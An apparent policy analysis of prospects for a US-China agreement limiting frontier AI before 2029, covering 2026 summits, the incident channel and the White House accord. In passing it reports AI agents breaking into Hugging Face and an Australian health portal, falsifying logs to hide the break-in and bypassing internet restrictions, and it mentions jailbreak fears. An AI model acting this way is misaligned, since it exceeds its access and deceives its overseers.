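# Prospects for a formal US-China agreement limiting frontier AI training or deployment before 2029

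## What would count as a formal agreement to limit frontier AI

A formal agreement between the United States and China to limit frontier AI would require both governments to stop their developers from building or releasing some of the most capable AI systems, or to allow it only under agreed conditions. No such agreement exists as of early December 2026. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and after each meeting at least one side announced some understanding about AI. None of these understandings limits which AI systems developers can build or release.

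### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The set changes every few months. In April 2026 it included Claude Mythos, which had found previously unknown software flaws and which its US developer, Anthropic, decided not to release to the public.

A training run is the computation that produces or improves a model. Many thousands of chips work for weeks or months to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Developers and regulators measure the size of a run by its compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second at its peak, so a hundred thousand H100s working at 40 per cent of that rate would take about 29 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report any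 training run above 10²⁶ FLOP to the government. An agreement could use the same kind of threshold to forbid larger runs instead of only requiring developers to report them.

Deployment means using a trained model inside the company that made it or releasing it to customers or the public. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), an analysis for the Brookings Institution, describes a case with several degrees of deployment. Anthropic first gave Mythos only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for hardening software against attack, which had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries by July. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards that block sensitive questions on cybersecurity and biology. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to both models, and Anthropic took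 Fable 5 off the market. The government later lifted the controls on Fable 5 but limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved US users. A government can therefore restrict deployment by a domestic developer within days. Under an agreement with China, the US would accept such a restriction as an obligation to a rival.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run it. Well-known examples include the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Almost all Chinese models are open, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. Users can alter such a model without the developer knowing, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A limit on deploying these models therefore has to take effect before publication.

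Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Under nuclear treaties, inspectors have visited missile bases and counted warheads. For AI, verification might mean counting the chips in a data centre or recording what those chips do.

### Form and content

Two governments can record an understanding in more or less binding ways. At the less binding end, each publishes its own account and, with no common text, can later hold to that version. The United States and China did this in September 2026. China's official list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in item seven. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), lists a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The White House also reported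 an agreement to use the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, which the Chinese list does not mention. These differences are small, but the two accounts of the May summit differed more. The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) found that they diverged on commercial details, geopolitics and what would happen next with export controls on rare earths.

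A joint statement removes that problem because both sides publish the same words, but such statements can be rare. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025) described the one the two countries issued in May 2025 as the first on trade in many years.

The next level is a political commitment, a promise between governments that is not binding under international law. A joint statement can contain one, and it ranks higher on the scale when it includes a promise to do, or not do, something specific. The US government considered the 2015 Iran nuclear deal a political commitment. The deal capped the purity and quantity of Iran's enriched uranium and let inspectors check compliance. The United States withdrew in 2018.

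The next level up is an executive agreement, such as the 1979 US-China agreement on science and technology, which is binding in international law and which a US president can conclude without a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The highest level is a treaty that the Senate has approved and the president has ratified, such as New START of 2010, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The difference between an executive agreement and a treaty matters mainly inside the United States, since either would bind the United States in its relations with China.

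The other scale is content, meaning what the two sides promise. It runs roughly from what costs a developer nothing to what costs it most:

- talking about risks
- notifying each other of incidents
- sharing test methods, for instance how to find out before release whether a model helps with building a biological weapon
- banning particular uses, such as letting a model decide on a nuclear launch
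- limiting deployment, for instance by forbidding the release of any model that fails an agreed test
- limiting training, for instance by a ceiling in FLOP or a pause

Whether an agreement is legally binding is separate from how much it restricts the parties. The Iran nuclear deal was non-binding but set strict limits subject to inspection, while the 1979 US-China science agreement is binding but mostly provides for cooperation. A signing ceremony is therefore poor evidence that anyone has accepted a restriction. The table sorts agreements by both measures and includes three US-China statements on AI.

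| Content | Separate statements | Joint statement | Political commitment | Executive agreement | Ratified treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not stated | "Joint guardrails", November 2026 (US side only) | | | | |
| Talking | | | | | |
| Notifying incidents | Incident channel, September 2026 | | | | |
| Sharing test methods | | | | | |
| Banning particular uses | Human control of nuclear weapons, November 2024 | | | | |
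| Limiting deployment | | | would count, non-binding | would count, binding | would count, binding |
| Limiting training | | | would count, non-binding | would count, binding | would count, binding |

All three sit in the weakest column, and none is in the bottom two rows.

In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". MacCarthy and Schonander argue that this was not a formal agreement, because the two sides negotiated when and where to say it and neither made its own restraint depend on the other's. One could still call it a political commitment, but it would not be a commitment to limit frontier AI, since it concerns who decides on a nuclear strike and does not restrict what developers train or release.

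The incident channel of September 2026 is a line of communication for serious AI incidents, and even listing it in the table is generous. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would tell the other. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the working groups it set up could help keep disputes from escalating. That would be useful, but it would not restrict what developers can do.

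The "joint guardrails" are harder to classify because they have no known content. Trump announced them at a White House press briefing on 20 November, the day after he met Xi in Shenzhen, saying that the two of them were "going to do" some. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no detail on what they would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. The Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, but it mentions no guardrails. The two countries did have an opportunity to draft a joint text, since Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that they and Russia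 released a written declaration on nuclear risks in Shenzhen that same day. Because nobody has specified what the guardrails are, they are the only one of the table's three entries that could still become a limit.

A fourth understanding, also from Shenzhen, looks more like a restriction. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement. According to VOA, no written statement after the talks included this. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how it would work. If both governments did write it down, it could pass for a limit on deployment, since armed forces could use AI only with a human involved. But the rule would apply to a crude targeting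 program from ten years ago as much as to a frontier model. It belongs with the bans on particular uses, because no AI company would have to train less or release anything later. Bessent made much the same point when he said, in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

### The test

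An arrangement counts as a formal limit if both governments publicly accept the same obligation and that obligation restricts the training or deployment of frontier AI.

Parallel action can meet the first condition, as can an arms-control deal. MacCarthy and Schonander distinguish an arms-control deal, in which each side holds back because the other does, from parallel action, in which each adopts a measure for its own reasons and the two compare notes. They favour parallel action and want no binding treaty on AI at all. If Washington and Beijing both declared that they would allow no training run above a stated size, that would count as a political commitment to a limit, even if each would have done the same alone. The test counts such declarations because outsiders can read a published promise but can rarely tell what a government would have done without it. As a result, it may credit diplomacy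 with some restraint that would have happened anyway. Two separate statements would be enough if they contained the same promise, and so would a multilateral convention that both countries join.

Measures that one government takes at home do not count. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House on 3 December set dates for the Trump administration's accord with leading US AI companies. The companies are to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026 and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January 2027. Even if Beijing obtained identical pledges from Chinese companies, neither state would have an obligation to the other. Export controls do not count either, because China has not agreed to them. The US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions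 on advanced chips on 16 November, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. These restrictions may limit Chinese training runs more than a mild treaty would.

The second condition is that the obligation must limit real systems. A ceiling so high that no developer could reach it before 2029 would fail this condition, as would a duty only to test models and report the results. A promise by both governments to block the release of any frontier model that fails a common test would meet it, as would a shared ban on publishing the weights of frontier models. Neither measure would halt AI development, but the condition does not require that.

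Binding agreements and political commitments need separate estimates because their probabilities differ greatly. Two leaders can make a political commitment in a day by agreeing to a page of text at a summit. A binding agreement also has to get through legal procedures, which for a treaty include a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. People who give a single probability for "an agreement" have usually made an unstated assumption about whether a political commitment counts.

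### The deadline

The period from 4 December 2026 to 1 January 2029 is just under 25 months and falls entirely within Trump's presidency, which ends on 20 January 2029. On the American side, an agreement before the deadline therefore depends very largely on what Trump will want and can deliver.

The makeup of the Congress Trump will face is also nearly fixed. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Democrats won both chambers on 3 November 2026, and the new Congress sits from 3 January 2027 to 3 January 2029. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that Trump has had less room to deliver on his promises since the vote. This hinders a treaty more than a political commitment, which needs no vote in Congress.

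The last eight weeks before the deadline are less useful for reaching an agreement than earlier ones. Americans elect Trump's successor on 7 November 2028, and Beijing would then be dealing with an outgoing president. Chinese negotiators would have reason to worry that the next president might abandon the agreement, as Trump abandoned the Iran nuclear deal, to which China was a party, three years after Barack Obama's government concluded it.

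Both governments must publicly accept the obligation before 1 January 2029, but the limit itself may start later. A treaty still awaiting Senate approval on that date would count as a political commitment, since the two states would have promised to keep to a limit but would not yet be legally bound by it. A one-year pause on large training runs, announced in December 2028, would also count. A far stricter agreement that the next president signed in February 2029 would not count, so a low probability for this period is not a forecast that the two countries will never agree on a limit.

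## What the two governments have said and agreed on AI since 2023

Any limit that the United States and China agree on before 2029 will have to build on contacts that began in November 2023. Since then, their leaders have raised AI at six in-person meetings, and their officials have held two confirmed rounds of AI talks, in May 2024 and September 2026. The two governments usually describe the results in separate statements, and one sometimes announces an agreed point that the other leaves out.

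### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023. They agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), an academic account of the talks from Fudan University in China. They committed only to holding talks, and their officials met six months later.

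American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, a special assistant to the president, and Seth Center of the State Department led a team of American technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander call this a mismatch and blame it for the discussion's drift into politics and trade. They also write that the meeting focused on military uses of AI. Fudan University gives a wider agenda of technological risks, global governance and each side's other concerns, and describes the exchanges as "in-depth, professional, and constructive". Both descriptions could be accurate if each delegation came to discuss something different. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, rates the dialogue's outcomes as modest in *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*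 (2025).

The two presidents made the most specific promise so far when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House published the affirmation and the official Chinese summary echoed it, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. In the White House's account, both leaders also stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Geneva delegations had apparently not discussed nuclear decisions, so the AI dialogue contributed little to the promise.

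China had never made such a statement before. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called it an important first step, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). The United States gave up nothing new, because Biden's national security memorandum of the previous month had already barred AI from bypassing the launch procedures. China did change its position, having resisted nuclear arms talks for months and avoided any public declaration on the subject, according to Nover's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024). The Lima statement is therefore evidence that China will publicly accept a specific rule when Washington presses for it, at least where the rule requires it to give up little.

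Biden left office in January 2025, and the new administration did not put a second round of the AI dialogue on its agenda. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October 2025, Xi listed AI among the areas where the two countries could work together, along with telecom fraud and infectious diseases. According to The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in 'Truly Great Meeting'* (2025), it was unclear how the White House had responded. The article also noted that several informal US-China deals had collapsed that year because the two sides disagreed about what the terms were.

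Reports on some websites that the two countries concluded an AI accord in Geneva in January 2026 are almost certainly false. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University wrote in early September, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), that the last official AI dialogue had taken place in May 2024. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), citing Reuters, likewise described the talks then planned for September as the first under Trump.

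### Beijing, May 2026

Before Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, China proposed a formal AI dialogue led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Liao Min, a Chinese vice finance minister. Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves* reported low expectations because neither ministry specialises in AI. But White House officials accepted that models like Mythos made a "channel of communication" with China essential.

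Bessent announced the talks on 14 May, telling CNBC that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking". He said they would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Taken literally, this went further than anything either government has since put in writing. To keep the strongest models away from criminals and terrorists, the two governments would have to stop developers from releasing them as open-weight models. That would limit deployment, mainly by Chinese developers. Bessent did not state this implication. Fudan University interprets his remark as an attempt to focus the talks on a threat both countries share rather than on what the two states do themselves.

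Trump, on the flight home, said that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails".

The official texts were more cautious. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit, published on 17 May, did not mention the dialogue. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was asked about AI at his daily briefing. He said the two heads of state had held constructive exchanges on AI and had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* observed after the briefing that the White House had still not formally announced the dialogue, although Trump and Bessent had more or less confirmed it in interviews.

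One possible reason is that the White House wanted a document that advertised deals, and a dialogue with no agenda is hard to present as a deal. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts of the whole summit and found a "mutually useful ambiguity", with Washington advertising deals and Beijing advertising a doctrine.

Other websites claim that Trump and Xi signed an AI safety pact in Beijing. Guo did not mention a pact on 19 May. On 25 May, Fudan University noted that neither side had fully disclosed even the arrangements or agenda for the talks.

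### Washington, September 2026

Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng held the talks in New York just before Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI. They had already met in Geneva in 2024, so this must mean the first under the new arrangement. According to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Bessent said the US had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents related to national security.

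In Geneva the American team came from the White House and the State Department. In 2026 Bessent handled AI along with tariffs, partly because David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had left that post in March. Bessent and his Chinese counterpart can therefore exchange a concession on AI for one on something else, and looser US chip controls were among Xi's main requests that week. But a trade dispute could now interrupt the AI talks too.

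Trump, meanwhile, was publicly arguing against new rules. He told the UN General Assembly that week that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of 24 September he posted that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same. Hours later, beside Trump at the White House, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control". *習近平訪美｜華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*, an article by 李, the head of a Chinese institute for technology and cybersecurity, reports that Xi proposed in the talks that the two countries continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. These statements do not fit Trump's description of the Chinese position, though they do not commit China to a limit.

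Both governments then published lists of results. The table compares the AI items in the White House fact sheet, as The Korea Times quotes it, with those in the original Chinese text of China's official list, Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026).

| | White House | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI dialogue |
| Its status | the two countries "established" it | the two sides agreed to establish it |
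| Its purpose | to exchange views on risks and benefits | to exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | in November 2026 |
| Incidents | agreement to set up a bilateral communication channel | agreement to set up a communication channel |
| Terminology | both agreed to use "super intelligence" | not mentioned |

Apart from the terminology, the two versions match almost clause by clause and in the same order, so officials probably settled the wording together before each side published it. This is an improvement on May, when only China had a formal text on the dialogue. But the agreed wording is weaker than what Bessent described in May, with an exchange of views replacing his protocol to keep models from non-state actors. He still named the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to such groups as a possible topic, along with AI agents that escape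 control.

The disagreement over the name is trivial, but it helps in interpreting later American claims. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like his term. China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "attaches importance to the US side's position and respects the US side's wording", in a statement quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and it kept using "artificial intelligence". The White House called this an agreement, but China's response was closer to politely not objecting.

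#### What the incident channel lacks

Neither text defines an incident. Bessent had proposed a mechanism for national security incidents, but the published versions dropped that qualification, and in November he spoke of "serious incidents". Specialists interviewed by VOA differed on where the threshold might lie. Paul Triolo, a China and technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, thought a likely trigger was an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing the hospital to close.

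These two thresholds would produce very different amounts of traffic. In the summer of 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide the break-in. Triolo's threshold would cover this incident, but Chan's might not, because the agents did not shut down anything like a hospital. An OpenAI agent also breached an Australian government health data portal, but Triolo's threshold would not cover that breach because it happened in a third country.

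The texts also do not specify who would operate the channel. Triolo thought it would need dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. So far the negotiators have been finance and trade officials. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, added that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly, which would require a way for the engineers who notice the problem to alert the top of each government.

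The texts also don't settle what information each side would share. Triolo pointed out that both governments would first need to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, since they can't share what they don't know. He also thought the channel's durability would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. But a useful warning about how an agent escaped its controls would also reveal something about the model and its weaknesses to a rival.

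These details were still open two months later, on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, when Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that the two sides were due to define them in the following days. Arrangements for military crises are further along. The Chinese list of September mentions a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication that the two armed forces agreed to sign soon, but no such document for AI incidents.

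After the summit, each side returned to its usual position. Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had argued that the brakes should be fitted before setting off. On 28 September, Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI governance and repeated that China wanted the United Nations to have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Bessent had said in May that the United States would put its own best practices and values into AI models and "roll those out to the world". The two governments have agreed to talk but disagree about who should write the rules.

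### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November, nine days before the next summit, Bessent gave a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance the new dialogue, which he said should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Sharing test methods would go further than notifying each other of accidents, but this was only an expectation, and neither side has since announced such an exchange.

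Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識* lists the members of both delegations, and neither list includes an official whose main job is AI. Trump's delegation included Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer. Xi's included He Lifeng and Wang Yi, as well as the finance minister and the head of the economic planning commission.

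Afterwards the American side described what the two leaders had agreed on AI at least four times, in different words each time.

| What the American side claimed | Who and where | Closest Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
| Some minimum limits on AI would be good | Trump to NBC, 19 November | none |
| The two would work together on reasonable safety rules | Trump to Fox News, 19 November | closer coordination to prevent AI risks |
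| The two would do "joint guardrails" | Trump at the White House, 20 November | none |
| Humans must be involved in major military decisions that use AI | Bessent to CNBC, 20 November | AI should always remain under human control |

The NBC interview is the most revealing of the four, because the reporter asked what the minimum would be. Trump replied that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to 張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. If so, they can hardly have agreed on the contents of the "joint guardrails" that he announced the next day. He had already used the word "guardrails" six months earlier, on the way home from Beijing, but his wording had since changed from "possibly working together" to "going to do".

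That would be a real change of position if Trump had kept to it, but his remarks that week conflicted. VOA reports that he said in his speech at the APEC summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, which he called "almost completely good". He may see no contradiction, since two leaders could set rules between themselves without an international body. But he would still have to believe that a joint rule did not stifle AI, and a ceiling on training runs would be hard to describe that way. His remarks show that he now likes the idea of a deal on AI with Xi, but they are poor evidence of what he would sign.

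Bessent's military claim is more specific and has a partial Chinese counterpart. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) pairs it with Xi's call at the meeting, as reported by Xinhua, for the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep the technology "under human control". The Chinese embassy in Washington issued nearly the same sentence that day, according to Nieuws.nl's *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde AI-regels*. The Chinese wording does not mention military operations. Xi had also used the phrase about human control at the White House in September, so it was already Beijing's standard wording before the Shenzhen meeting.

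Bessent may have heard Xi apply the formula to the armed forces at the meeting, or he may have drawn that conclusion himself. When Biden and Xi agreed on human control of nuclear weapons in Lima in 2024, both governments included it in their accounts of the meeting. No similar sentence appeared this time, which suggests that the two sides had not settled on one. This does not show that Xi disagrees, and the rule could still appear in a later text.

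After the Beijing meeting in May, China issued a formal statement on the AI dialogue, and the Americans confirmed it in interviews. After Shenzhen, by contrast, the Americans made the larger claims, again mostly in interviews, and the Chinese accounts were narrower. In both cases the firmest evidence is what both governments put in writing, which for Shenzhen includes nothing specific on AI.

According to UDN's report, the two sides agreed in Shenzhen to draw up a written action plan for their "constructive relationship of strategic stability", the general formula that Trump and Xi adopted in Beijing. The plan could include a clause on AI, but the report does not mention one.

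#### Did the November round take place?

Both governments had announced a round of the AI dialogue for November. Neither government's account of the Shenzhen summit confirms that the round took place, and neither does coverage by major news organisations. Officials may have met without publicity or postponed the round, or the two governments may have counted the leaders' meeting as the dialogue. The Korea Times had already read the White House's phrase "next exchange" as a reference to the summit, and Bessent's speech of 10 November is compatible with this reading. The leaders' one-hour meeting also covered trade, Taiwan, Iran and drugs, which would have left little time for technical questions about AI.

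The other mechanisms from the same summits have a clearer public record. China's commerce ministry announced that the Board of Trade, created by the two countries to negotiate tariff cuts on non-sensitive goods, first met by video on 13 November. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, adds that the board's working group on agriculture was due to meet soon. George Chen of The Asia Group told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI and chip controls, and that the two sides might want to begin with something easy.

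Trump and Xi should meet again at the Group of 20 (G20) summit in Miami in December, which would be their fourth meeting of the year. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints a White House fact sheet stating that each leader intends to attend the summit the other hosts, though this is not quite a confirmation. Reports of the Shenzhen meeting do not mention an AI text for Miami, but the summit is the next obvious occasion for the two governments to give the guardrails some content.

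### From talking to limiting

The leaders' contacts on AI have become more frequent. After Lima, 18 months passed before they next agreed anything on the subject. They met again four months after Beijing, and again two months after that. This is partly because in 2026 China hosted APEC, the United States hosts the G20, and each president visited the other. Neither country hosts either summit in 2027, so the pace of 2026 is a poor guide to the next two years. Talks between officials would be a better sign of lasting work, but only two rounds in three years have been confirmed by either government.

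The content of the agreements has changed more slowly. At Woodside the two governments agreed to talk about AI, and in September 2026 they agreed to do so again and to set up a channel for incidents. The channel is the only new kind of promise both have put in writing under Trump. Bessent's exchange of test methods will be another if it takes place. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship allows.

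No text since 2023 limits the training or release of a frontier model or commits the two governments to negotiate such a limit. The only specific restriction both have published is still the sentence on nuclear weapons from Lima, which is two years old and was agreed under a different American president. The strongest evidence of movement towards a limit is Trump's spoken promise of guardrails. It deserves some weight because he had publicly ruled out any change only eight weeks before, and he could agree to a short political commitment just as quickly. But he could also drop the idea, and Beijing's published accounts so far do not mention a promise of guardrails that could be used to hold him to it.

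## How each government treats frontier AI at home and in trade

Trump's promise of "joint guardrails" is less credible because his government has mostly asked American companies to police themselves on frontier AI. It has reserved its compulsory powers for deciding which foreigners can use their models and chips. China regulates AI services more tightly, largely through the agency that controls online content, but Chinese companies publish almost all their models for anyone to download. Neither government is known to have made a developer train less because of what the finished model might be able to do.

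### Trump on regulation

Until November 2026, Trump almost always opposed AI rules. In December 2025 he signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge the AI laws of states such as California in court, according to Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*. The order also told David Sacks, then his AI adviser, to prepare a single federal law to replace them. When technology executives pressed for regulation in September 2026, Trump answered that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*. That month he also phoned Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Over the speakerphone, Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*.

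Trump's tone changed after the midterm elections. In an interview that CBS broadcast on 8 November, he said he would "absolutely" work with Democrats on AI safety. "I don't mind guardrails," he said, as long as they did not leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said had no guardrails. He did not make clear what level of safeguards he had in mind (*Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026).

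If Trump means the condition he set, he will resist any rule that binds only American companies, and may accept only a limit that binds Chinese companies equally. That would favour an agreement with Xi over a domestic law. But in the same interview he said that whoever wins the AI race wins, and that the United States was ahead. That view gives him little reason to accept a limit that stops both countries where they are.

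He also seems to have been thinking more about punishment than limits. The interviewer, Ross Douthat, pointed out that some executives put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 per cent. Trump replied that the danger was less real than people said and that the Justice Department could manage it. He said he had advised the head of one large AI company, whom he did not name, to prepare for prison. Unlike prosecution, a limit on training or deployment has to work before something goes wrong.

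### The White House accord

The administration's main domestic measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies promise four layers of checks:

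1. controls inside the company that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
2. an internal team that makes sure these controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. a committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

The first layer covers models "during training and deployment", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). It names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the companies also promise that their models will not hack into technical systems in unintended ways. The Trump administration has therefore endorsed monitoring frontier models while they are still in training. But the companies promise only to monitor and to fix what they find. They have not agreed on a result that would require them to stop a training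 run or hold back a release.

The companies also keep control of how they are checked. Under the accord, the government appoints no auditor and sets no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and the companies are to work out standards among themselves. Basu's (2026) *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* concluded that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

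The administration has followed up faster than one might expect for a voluntary promise. Its AI task force adopted a charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), and agreed on deadlines with the companies on 3 December. Besides hiring the auditor, each company is to form its internal team by 31 December and announce how it will keep its models from accessing technical systems "in unexpected ways". Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to CNA (2026). The accord remains "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

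The accord could lead to an agreement with China in two ways. Its signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and once the United States had a legal standard, it could ask China to match it. Alternatively, the two leaders could announce that companies in both countries will undergo the same audits. This would be quick to arrange, and Trump might well call it a guardrail, but it would not limit AI unless companies had to withhold models that failed. The accord could also make a limit less likely by letting the administration argue that it has already dealt with the problem.

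In June the administration had issued a compulsory order restricting foreigners' access to Anthropic's models under the Export Administration Regulations, which govern sales of sensitive American technology. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of who controls frontier AI in the two governments, officials feared that foreign adversaries and non-state actors would "jailbreak" Claude Fable 5, or get around its safeguards. Anthropic took the model off the market altogether, so American customers also lost access for a time.

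The order is weaker evidence that Washington is ready to restrain American developers than its speed suggests. It was meant to keep a capability out of foreign hands, and it did not restrict Anthropic's training. The Asia Society suggests that it also gave other countries a reason to consider Chinese open models, which no American order can switch off. A restriction that binds only American companies can therefore send customers to Chinese ones, which is an argument for covering China too.

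### Pressure for limits inside the United States

The accord's clause on hacking responds to a series of 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into real systems, including Hugging Face and an Australian government health portal. OpenAI and Anthropic reacted by pausing some of their own work. OpenAI said in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it announced a wider pause covering training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, after an agent bypassed its internet restrictions, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

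These pauses matter for the prospects of an agreement because they show that a leading developer can choose to halt training and restart it later. They are weaker evidence about whether a developer would accept a halt imposed by someone else, because each company chose what to pause and kept the right to decide when to resume.

Some of the same companies then asked for a slower pace across the industry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and an employees' letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* also circulated. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk joined Amodei in asking the government to slow the technology down, according to Financial Express. Companies usually lobby against limits on their products, so their support removes one obstacle, but Trump rejected the idea within days. If a company favours a common slowdown because it fears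 losing ground by slowing alone, its support also depends on whether the rule really covers its rivals, including the Chinese ones.

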